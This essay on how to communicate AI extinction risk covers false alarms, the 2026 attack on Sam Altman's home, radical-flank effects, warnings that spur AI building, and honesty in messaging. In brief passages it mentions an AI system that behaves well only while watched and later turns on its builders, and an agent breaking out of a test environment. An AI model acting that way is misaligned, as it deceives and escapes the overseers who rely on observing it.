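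A warning about AI is unlikely to make people flee, because people tend to flee when they think they can still escape, and there is nowhere to run from a dangerous AI system. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, reporters described people buying a book, reading Wikipedia and contacting politicians, which are all reasonable responses to alarming news. A likelier harm is lasting distress for some people, who might lose sleep, leave university or spend their savings because they expect the world to end. Surveys could ask about these decisions directly, since a question about "concern" would miss them. A speaker can reduce this harm by saying how uncertain the danger is and what people are doing about it, which also guards against the helplessness that can follow a frightening message.

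False reassurance can also do harm. The US Army said that destroying its chemical weapons could not release any of the chemicals. When some did escape, it said there had been no danger. University of Arizona researchers found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, and Clarke worries that these people may not believe it in a real emergency.

### Crying wolf

People can also lose trust in a speaker who warns of dangers that don't arrive. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. OpenAI released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have cited the episode ever since. At a New York Times event in 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing systems and the world didn't end.

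The best evidence on whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings comes from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, with other factors held constant. They did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, so an unmeasured difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

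Surveys are less consistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. But nearly 90% of warnings in the average respondent's county had been false, and for about 30% of respondents all of them had, so the survey had few people with reliable warnings for comparison. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that the county's rate did predict whether they had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. People may become less responsive without noticing, in which case asking them whether they still trust a speaker won't reveal the problem.

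In extreme cases the loss of trust is obvious. A faulty alarm went off repeatedly in Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

Warning less often can also do harm. US forecasters recently raised the threshold for tornado warnings, which reduces false alarms but makes them miss more storms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice lead to deaths at about the same rate, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other.

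### Why a correct warning usually looks wrong

Suppose a speaker correctly says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years. There is then a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens in that time, and if none does, many people will say the speaker was wrong.

How much trust the speaker *should* lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that the speaker's figure and a sceptic's figure of 1% are equally likely to be right. The table shows how much the listener should still believe the speaker's figure after ten years in which the event doesn't happen.

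| Speaker's stated chance of catastrophe | Listener's belief in the speaker's figure beforehand | Belief after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% |

In the first row, a quiet decade has a 90% chance if the speaker is right and a 99% chance if the sceptic is right, so the listener's belief that the speaker is right becomes 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or 48%. A quiet decade is therefore very weak evidence against a 10% warning, but strong evidence against a 90% one.

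A dated prediction such as "AI will kill everyone by 2030" is false if anyone is alive on 1 January 2031, but a dated probability such as "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030" can't be refuted by a single outcome. This protects careless speakers as well as honest ones. Critics are right to be suspicious of a claim if no year without a catastrophe could ever count against it.

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to credit those who had warned of it. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored dates with two-digit years, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

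Speakers can build a track record with smaller forecasts. For example, they could publish the probability that an AI agent will break out of a test environment in the next year, or that a company will report a certain kind of incident. Someone who gives 20 separate events a 10% chance each should expect about two to happen. If none do, that is only weak evidence of exaggeration, because an accurate forecaster would get the same result about 12% of the time. With 50 such forecasts, that chance falls to 0.5%, so if none of the events happened, it would be strong evidence of exaggeration.

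Someone can ask for safety tests on a new model because it has a small chance of being dangerous, without predicting a catastrophe. Critics sometimes treat calls for regulation like this as failed predictions. Speakers can prevent this misunderstanding by giving the probability along with the request, and experiments suggest that this also makes people more likely to follow the advice.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. When protection cost 75 tokens, it was worth buying only if the chance of a loss was above 75%. Each round, some students saw only the probability of a loss, some saw only advice on whether to pay or take the risk, and some saw both. When paying was the better choice, students who saw only the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those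 who saw only advice and 82% for those who saw both.

False alarms explain part of the gap. Each earlier wrong forecast cut the estimated odds of students acting on the next alarm by about 5% if they could see the probability, and by about 9% if they saw only advice. In a second study, explaining how the advice was calculated didn't help students as much as giving them the probability. But advice alone worked slightly better when the right choice was what most students would have done anyway. Expensive measures against AI risk depart from the usual course, so giving a probability should help.

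LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found something similar when participants decided whether to salt icy roads. Adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and the quality of decisions, while slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change either. Participants in both experiments got feedback after each decision, whereas people who hear a warning about extinction get none. Even so, a speaker who has made a mistaken forecast can follow the same principle by publishing it alongside their other forecasts, with the probability they originally gave.

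### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and other charges (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In June, police were looking into whether he had help (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). His lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF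 home*, 2026), and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

There is good evidence that he feared extinction. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO* reports that, according to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that referred to "our impending extinction", named technology leaders and advocated violence. Before the attack, he had also told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. It is less clear how far this belief caused the attack. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly supported peaceful measures. He had posted in PauseAI's online forum two years earlier, but Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported that nobody knew why he had gone from talking to violence.

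In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that apocalyptic language makes such attacks more likely. People who think the end is near may accept greater risks and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She cites this attack, the use of apocalyptic ideas by Islamic State and the far right, and the "Zizians", a group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat. She accepts that AI companies must be open about risks but wants them to rely on facts instead of fear.

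The mechanism is plausible, but all of Abrams's examples are people who turned violent, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of those people attack anyone, so the belief alone can't be enough to make someone violent.

Support for violence may also depend on whether people think they can achieve change, how they feel about their opponents and the language they hear. Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) surveyed Muslims in India, Muslims in Britain and German students who opposed tuition fees. People who believed their group could achieve change were more willing to take part in lawful protest and less willing to support violence or other extreme acts. Anger was mostly associated with lawful protest, while contempt for opponents was associated with support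 for extreme acts. In experiments by Nathan Kalmoe (2014), mildly violent metaphors in political messages, such as "fight", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. These findings concern attitudes, and very few people who express support for violence commit it.

These findings agree with *Death and Desperation*, a short, anonymous forum post about how "Death With Dignity" might affect readers. The writer feared that people who feel threatened and see no other options may come to find violence appealing. The research gives more reason to worry about telling people that peaceful efforts are hopeless and AI developers are contemptible than about telling them that the danger is grave.

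Some evidence also supports people who defend speaking openly about extinction. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, as did the Future of Life Institute, another group critical of AI companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that decades of climate change warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. It adds that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that if AI safety groups stayed silent, people would still be angry but would lack that alternative.

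The comparison with climate change is reassuring but not conclusive, because some radical environmentalists committed arson. The point about anger is stronger, because many of the people who praised the attack online seemed to resent powerful executives more than they feared extinction, and ending extinction warnings would not reduce that resentment.

No survey could measure a warning's effect on violence. If one in ten million listeners later turned violent, an audience of 100 million would include ten of them, but a poll of 2,000 would almost certainly include none. A speaker with a very large audience therefore has to think about its least stable members without knowing who they are.

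Speakers can say that violence is wrong and also explain why it would fail. An attack on one executive would leave every other company still working on AI, and it would make it harder to reach the agreements that could slow them all down. Listeners need to hear this reasoning because someone who believes everyone will die may otherwise conclude that anything is justified. Speakers should also avoid violent language, even as exaggeration. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording.

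People who run a forum or campaign group can watch for members who praise attackers, collect executives' addresses or say that lawful work is pointless. They should decide in advance whom to call, because someone in a mental health crisis needs care, while a specific threat is a matter for the police.

### When extreme tactics help or hurt moderates

An extreme act can affect support for people who had nothing to do with it. Researchers call the most extreme part of a movement its *radical flank*, and the two best-known sets of experiments on its effects appear to disagree.

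Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Some protesters behaved moderately, while others used extreme tactics such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. People supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, mainly because they found the tactics immoral and could no longer identify with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, people also supported the cause less.

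Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group in the same movement varied. When the second group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more, because it seemed more reasonable by contrast. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

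Both results can be true, because extreme tactics may hurt the group that uses them and help another group in the same movement that visibly does not. The second effect depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found signs of this second effect outside the laboratory. After the British group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway, people who had become more aware of the group tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

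These studies give no reason to welcome violence. They measured what people said shortly after reading about or seeing a protest, not the harm to victims or any government crackdown. Historical evidence is less favourable to extreme tactics. Omar Wasow (2020) estimated that peaceful civil rights protests in the United States raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

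None of these studies concerned AI. The American movement against dangerous AI is small. Transformer reported that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Few members of the public can tell AI safety groups apart, so an attack by someone loosely connected to one group may damage the reputation of all of them. A quick, unambiguous condemnation is therefore valuable because it helps people see that the groups are separate.

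Researchers could test this by telling some people about the firebombing and others about an unrelated crime, then asking everyone whether they support a moderate group's proposal for safety tests. Half of those who read about the firebombing would also read the group's condemnation of it. If support fell only among those who didn't read the condemnation, campaigners would know how much condemning the attack helps.

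Backlash can also come from people with something to lose. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million to promote the industry's interests. Milder warnings probably wouldn't prevent such opposition, because the fund's backers object to regulation itself.

### Warnings that attract builders

The last feared harm, and the hardest to reverse, is that warnings may lead some people to build extremely powerful AI. People who hear that AI could end humanity also learn how powerful it could become.

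A warning about AI risk has done harm at least once. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the risk of extinction from AI, and it partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to the publication Transformer. In a 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They founded OpenAI with others that year. DeepMind's founders had met their early investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, partly by helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the events he mentioned are real.

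It is much harder to say how far these warnings sped up AI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out, and Facebook had opened an AI laboratory the previous month. Both were responding to a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Google researchers working on translation invented the design behind modern language models in 2017. The technology would therefore have advanced without any warnings. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off the commercial rush, and nobody knows how much later another company would have done the same.

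A founder who fears AI can increase the risk by starting a safer company, because the extra competition may make both her company and its rival cut corners. Suppose she thinks a careless rival will build a powerful system with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that her own company would reduce this to 15%. If each is equally likely to get there first, the average risk falls to 17.5%, so founding the company seems worthwhile. But if competition adds three percentage points, the risk is 20.5%, and she has made things worse. The effect of competition is easy to leave out and hard to estimate.

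Governments have responded to warnings in the same way. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt set up a small committee, but the full American effort began only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence.

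Silence about a technology can also prompt others to build it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He took this as a sign that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. Demonstrations of a technology may matter more than either warnings or silence. Many observers trace China's 2017 national AI plan partly to the victories of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the best human players of the board game Go.

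The content of a warning probably affects how much it encourages builders. Einstein's letter described a weapon that would serve whoever had it, so the natural response was to get it first. A warning that nobody can control superintelligence gives a government less reason to race, because the winner would lose control along with everyone else. Altman's email combined fear with the belief that nobody could stop the technology. A speaker who explains how countries could stop it together and check each other's compliance gives listeners an alternative to building it themselves.

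By 2026 the leading companies and governments already knew that AI could become very powerful, so they learn little from another general warning. A warning is riskier when the speaker knows about an unpublished capability or a technique that makes systems stronger. The speaker can then tell the public what could go wrong and give the technical details only to people who can fix it. If founders later quote the warning to investors, or ministers quote it when they ask for money to catch up, it is having the wrong effect, and the speaker should say publicly that this is not the response they wanted.

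## Honesty when planning for reactions

Speakers can plan for people's reactions by choosing which danger to describe, what tone to use and who delivers the message. Some people who warn about AI think this habit gradually makes honest speakers dishonest. Others think it is irresponsible to warn people without considering how they will react. They disagree partly because they use "dishonest" for very different acts.

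### Lying, omission, emphasis and emotion

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 15% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. If she tells a journalist that the risk is negligible, she is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most common definition, on which a liar states something they believe to be false. Leaving something out is not lying on this definition, because the person has not stated it.

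Leaving out information can still deceive people. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts it as deception when someone leads another person to a false conclusion by deliberately withholding information. If a journalist asks a researcher which dangers of AI worry her and she lists only fraud and job losses, everything she says may be true, but the journalist will conclude that she fears nothing worse. If she declines to answer, the journalist at least knows that something is missing.

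Many people think misleading someone is less wrong than lying to them. Holger Baumann (2015), in *Gibt es einen moralisch relevanten Unterschied zwischen Lügen und Irreführen?*, tries to defend a moral difference between the two against the philosophers Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul, who reject it. Whoever is right, if a misleading letter leads a legislator to vote the wrong way, the accuracy of each sentence in it doesn't help the legislator.

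Speakers have to choose what to emphasise, since every message leaves out most of what they know. A talk about cloned voices doesn't have to mention extinction. Emphasis becomes misleading when listeners reasonably assume they are hearing what the speaker thinks matters most, and would decide differently if they knew what was left out.

Emotion needs a different test, because fear can be a fitting response to an accurate description of a danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples of tactics people use when reasons have failed, including exaggerating the advantages of a choice and putting someone in an emotional state that makes the choice seem more appropriate than it is. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whose account of manipulation *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential, argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's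 beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator thinks they should be. On this account, the researcher may show a disturbing film about extinction if she thinks viewers ought to be as frightened as it will make them. If she thinks a 15% risk calls for serious concern but uses the film to cause terror, she is manipulating them.

On Noggle's account, whether a speaker is manipulating people depends on the speaker's own standards. A campaigner who sincerely thinks everyone should be terrified isn't manipulating anyone, however badly he has misjudged the evidence. A speaker therefore has to ask both whether he thinks this much fear is right and whether his evidence supports that. The account may also count too much as manipulation. Telling an official that a safety law would win her votes may make her think about her career more than she should, but it hides nothing and she can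 weigh it for herself.

### The case against planning

In *Politics is way too meta* (2021), Rob Bensinger complains that people spend too much time discussing how others will react to a policy and too little discussing whether it would work. He argues that attention is limited, so a person absorbed in reactions neglects the policy, like a driver absorbed in a phone call. He also argues that predicting rejection helps to cause it. When a writer calls a good idea politically impossible, the next writer becomes more cautious about it, and readers take that caution as further evidence. An idea can become politically untouchable because everyone worries that somebody else will object, even if nobody does.

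The last premise is that people predict reactions badly. Bensinger quotes an account of how AI became an acceptable subject in 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking had written about the danger carefully and soberly, with little effect. Then Elon Musk casually remarked that AI was like "summoning the demon", and journalists found that the public didn't treat this as a blunder. A single case can't show that Musk's manner made the difference. Better evidence that people predict reactions badly comes from the climate experiment on tree planting, in which academics could not forecast how the messages would affect people's behaviour.

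Bensinger accepts that political feasibility matters, but he wants people to discuss it separately, after asking whether the policy is any good. One reader of *Politics is way too meta* replied that politics consists almost entirely of groups signalling to one another, so anyone interested in concrete questions should follow policy instead. Bensinger's argument is a good reason for the researcher to decide what she believes before thinking about her audience, but it is less useful for working out how to word a letter once she has decided.

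Anna Salamon, who co-founded a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, makes a related argument in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021). People and organisations that protect their reputation, in her sense, hold themselves to a fixed standard and want others to know it. Those that manage public relations try to predict what might upset others and avoid saying it. Since almost anything might upset somebody, they have no clear point at which to stop, and Salamon thinks they end up communicating very little. A researcher can check whether she has kept to a rule such as "I never give a probability I don't believe", which she can't do if her aim is to avoid every possible offence.

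Salamon offers no data or cases from her own work. A later reviewer agreed that the two approaches differ but thought people should treat her claim about the harm as a hypothesis to test on themselves.

Elford (2026) makes a similar distinction in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, arguing that holding back is harmful to the extent that people give in to judgements they don't share about what they may say or believe. The researcher uses her own judgement if she leaves extinction out of a talk on fraud because it is off topic, but she gives in to her colleagues' judgement if she thinks legislators need to hear about it and stays silent because her colleagues find it embarrassing. Elford does not count silence as self-censorship when speaking would destroy someone's career, because that person has no reasonable alternative.

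The harshest criticism of planning for reactions comes from *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, by Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture and his co-author Gabe. They write that they had often heard the same argument from people in AI safety, who said that stopping the development of human-level AI would be best but isn't feasible, and that asking for it would make officials take one's feasible proposals less seriously. These people concluded that one should be tactical, without telling outright lies.

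They reply that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people *is* lying, whatever the intention. This definition is broader than the common one, but close to how some researchers define dishonesty. According to Chicago Booth, Huppert and Levine call any communication that fosters false beliefs dishonest, including dodging a question.

Leahy and Gabe also think the tactic fails. People who stay silent make it harder for others to speak, and junior staff copy their leaders. Outsiders then mistake the silence for disagreement. Leahy and Gabe report often being told that most of the AI safety community opposed a halt, which they believed was false. Their main example was the support many safety researchers gave to *responsible scaling policies*, which let companies keep building stronger models as long as they meet safety conditions they have set.

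This can leave a group mistaken about its own members. Suppose 60 of its 100 members want a halt and 40 don't. All 40 state their view publicly, but only 15 of the 60 do, because the rest fear looking extreme. Anyone who counts public statements will put support at 15 out of 55, or 27%. Some of the 15 now think they belong to a small minority and stop speaking. When only six still speak, apparent support is 13%, although nobody has changed their mind.

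*On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the two, describes another way a group can lose track of the truth. Newcomers raise doubts, some of them justified. Because the group would lose a lot by changing course, older members develop ready answers and keep the ones that work best. Newcomers accept and repeat them in good faith, so even an honest member's statements reflect the group's interests more than the evidence.

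Both mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly they affect AI safety groups. An anonymous survey of members can guard against the first.

The replies to Leahy and Gabe exposed a weak premise in their argument, that the silent people agreed with them. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher they named, answered that he had never hidden his views. He said he had often argued that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, usually adding that this would have serious drawbacks and would need clearer evidence of danger. Another reader thought that many of the accused expected well-enforced safety rules to greatly reduce the risk without a halt, and so weren't hiding a wish for one. A colleague of Christiano's objected that accusations of bad faith make discussion almost impossible, so nobody should make them without strong evidence.

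Another person replied that people should say openly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but should not feel obliged to endorse a pause. He thought scientists helped the climate cause by calling climate change a real risk, but that pressure on them to call for shrinking the economy harmed it. The researcher who believes in a 15% risk may be unsure about a halt, and she can tell people both things.

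Readers also argued about an answer given at a US Senate hearing. A senator had asked about "apocalyptic" risks from AI and when they might arrive. Two witnesses played down the risks. The third, Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, said he didn't know. One participant in the discussion, Eli Tyre, had proposed that it is lying to answer a direct question in a way that implies a lower risk than you privately believe. Some thought Matheny's answer came close to this. Others thought he was talking about timing, and one called it hiding rather than lying. Nobody can settle this without knowing what he believed and how he understood the question. But a direct question leaves a speaker less freedom to choose what to emphasise, because the listener has said what they want to know.

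### The case for planning

Holden Karnofsky's *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023) explains how a true message can do harm. Suppose you want to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The first idea is easier to grasp, so your friend accepts it before understanding the second and rushes to help the right country or company build AI first. Karnofsky writes that he has seen this happen several times but gives no examples. His account fits cases in which warnings about AI have attracted people to building it.

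Karnofsky also worries about people who learn that AI is dangerous without learning why. If they think the danger is visible misbehaviour, they may relax once companies train it away. But a system could have learned to behave well only when people are watching, much as the cyclist Lance Armstrong passed for an unusually clean rider while doping. Karnofsky therefore wants speakers to explain how an AI system could turn against the people who built it, in enough detail that listeners could defend the idea in an argument.

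Leahy and Gabe criticise tacticians who tell people less, whereas Karnofsky's planning leads him to tell people more. He still disagrees with Leahy and Gabe about some messages. He thinks shouting "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good, partly by making the idea annoying. Someone who believes it should be illegal can satisfy all three by saying so and explaining why.

Risk communicators often hold speakers responsible for both what they say and what listeners understand. A forecaster who knows that many people misread a "30% chance of rain" should explain the figure, because otherwise she knowingly leaves them with a false belief.

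Leahy and Gabe can't consistently object to all planning around reactions, because they define lying by the false beliefs it predictably causes. Under that definition, a speaker who wants to avoid lying has to predict how people will interpret a message. *On lies and liars* allows that people can lie by accident, because they can't always tell how others will take a statement. Leahy and Gabe's complaint applies to speakers who predict that an honest statement will be unwelcome and replace it with one that leaves a false impression.

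### The same standard for high and low estimates

Bensinger defended "Death With Dignity" against a stricter standard for gloomy estimates, arguing that an ideal thinker would examine a high p(doom) and a low one equally hard. He also feared that a stricter standard for alarming views would encourage people to censor themselves. The reader he was answering had objected that Yudkowsky gave an extreme estimate without explaining what had made him more pessimistic, and said he had not asked for a stricter standard. The same objection applies to someone who gives a p(doom) of 0.1% without reasons.

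Even under the same standard, a claim that starts out less plausible needs more evidence. People disagree about which claim is less plausible. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies will find extinction surprising, while someone who thinks of it as a rival more intelligent than humans will find a safe outcome surprising. They need to argue about those starting points, and a rule about who may speak would only hide the disagreement.

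It would also distort what the public learns about expert opinion. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 5% and five put it at 30%, for an average of 17.5%. If critics demand so much more from the second group that three of them keep quiet, the average of the published estimates drops to about 12%.

High and low estimates of AI risk can both do harm, though of different kinds. A high estimate may cause distress, lead a student to abandon a degree or, very rarely, contribute to violence. A mistaken low estimate can do great harm by giving false reassurance. In 2009, days before an earthquake killed about 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a civil protection official said in a television interview that scientists saw no danger. A court convicted him of manslaughter, and appeal judges upheld the conviction because some victims had stayed indoors after hearing his reassurance.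 An official who hears that AI is almost certainly safe might similarly cancel the tests that would have revealed a problem.

Stating a high estimate of AI risk can have different consequences from stating a low one. That is a better reason to choose words carefully than to demand stronger evidence for one of the estimates. Someone with a high estimate should be gentler with a listener who is already distressed, and someone with a low estimate should say which precautions that estimate depends on.

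Anyone who wants others to keep their high estimates to themselves takes on a heavier burden of justification. Joshi argues in *The Censor's Burden* that a justified censor needs even stronger grounds than knowledge about the claim in question. He is writing about censorship in general, and disapproval from colleagues is much milder. Still, nobody knows that a p(doom) of 30% is too high, so a campaign to silence people who hold that estimate would fall far short of his standard.

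### A letter to a legislator

A speaker can test a message's honesty by asking whether they could tell the listener why they chose it. If the message would stop working once the listener knew the reason, it probably depends on deception. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics in 1795. He thought an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while its principle stays secret.

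The researcher with the 15% estimate wants a legislator to support independent tests of AI systems before release. She drafts three letters that all end with that request.

| Main text of the letter | Her reason for choosing it |
|---|---|
| "Criminals are using AI to clone voices and rob people. That is why I'm writing to you." | "I thought you'd stop reading if I mentioned extinction." |
| "AI is certain to kill everyone unless you act." | "I thought 15% wouldn't frighten you enough." |
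| "I think there's about a 15% chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from us. Many researchers would give a lower figure. Even if you agree with them, tests could also catch systems that make fraud easier." | "I wanted you to know my main reason, and I thought we might agree on the other one." |

The first letter is timid in the way Soares complains about. Its second sentence is false, since fraud is not why she is writing. Without that sentence, the letter would contain no lie, but the legislator would still assume that fraud was her main concern. He might offer her heavier penalties for voice cloning in place of the tests, which would address everything in the letter, and she would have to refuse without being able to explain why. If she then told him her reason, he could fairly object that she had decided for him what he was able to hear.

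Someone with larger worries about AI can make a letter about fraud honest by adding, "I have larger worries about AI, which I'd be glad to discuss, but this letter is about fraud." A fraud investigator who cares mainly about fraud wouldn't need the extra sentence. Arguing from nearer-term harms is fine when they actually support the request.

In the second letter, she lies about her belief to make the legislator more afraid than she thinks the evidence warrants. Suppose he would back an emergency ban on new AI systems only if he thought the chance of catastrophe was above 50%. The letter could lead him to vote for a ban that he would reject if he knew her real estimate. If she told him why she lied, he would have no reason to believe anything else she wrote. She would also lose most of her credibility if several years passed without a catastrophe.

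The third letter passes, because she could add her reason to the text without weakening it. The legislator can reject her estimate and still support the tests, and if he offers to deal only with fraud, both of them know what he has left out. But if she doesn't share his concern about fraud, or doubts that the tests would reduce it, she is using it as a pretext and should find another argument.

A researcher who accepts the disclosure test has to accept that honesty will sometimes lose her a vote. The legislator might stop reading at "kills everyone", in which case the first letter would have won his vote and the third would not. Nobody has compared letters like these on real legislators. Soares's story of the official who was already worried about superintelligence suggests that people may overestimate how much honesty will hurt their case, but one dinner can't show how often they do.

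The test also has limits. Someone who has promised to protect a source can't disclose every reason for their wording, although they can say that they are leaving something out. And some pressure works even when the speaker admits to it. A campaigner who tells a legislator, "I'm showing you photographs of my children so that you'll feel guilty if you vote no", has disclosed the reason and may still be manipulating him. When a message relies on strong feeling, the speaker also has to ask whether the feeling fits the facts.

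People can fool themselves about their reasons, too. The researcher might believe she led with fraud because it is easier to explain, when she was actually embarrassed. To guard against this, she can write down her reason before drafting the letter, then show both to someone who has worked for a legislator and ask whether the recipient would feel tricked.
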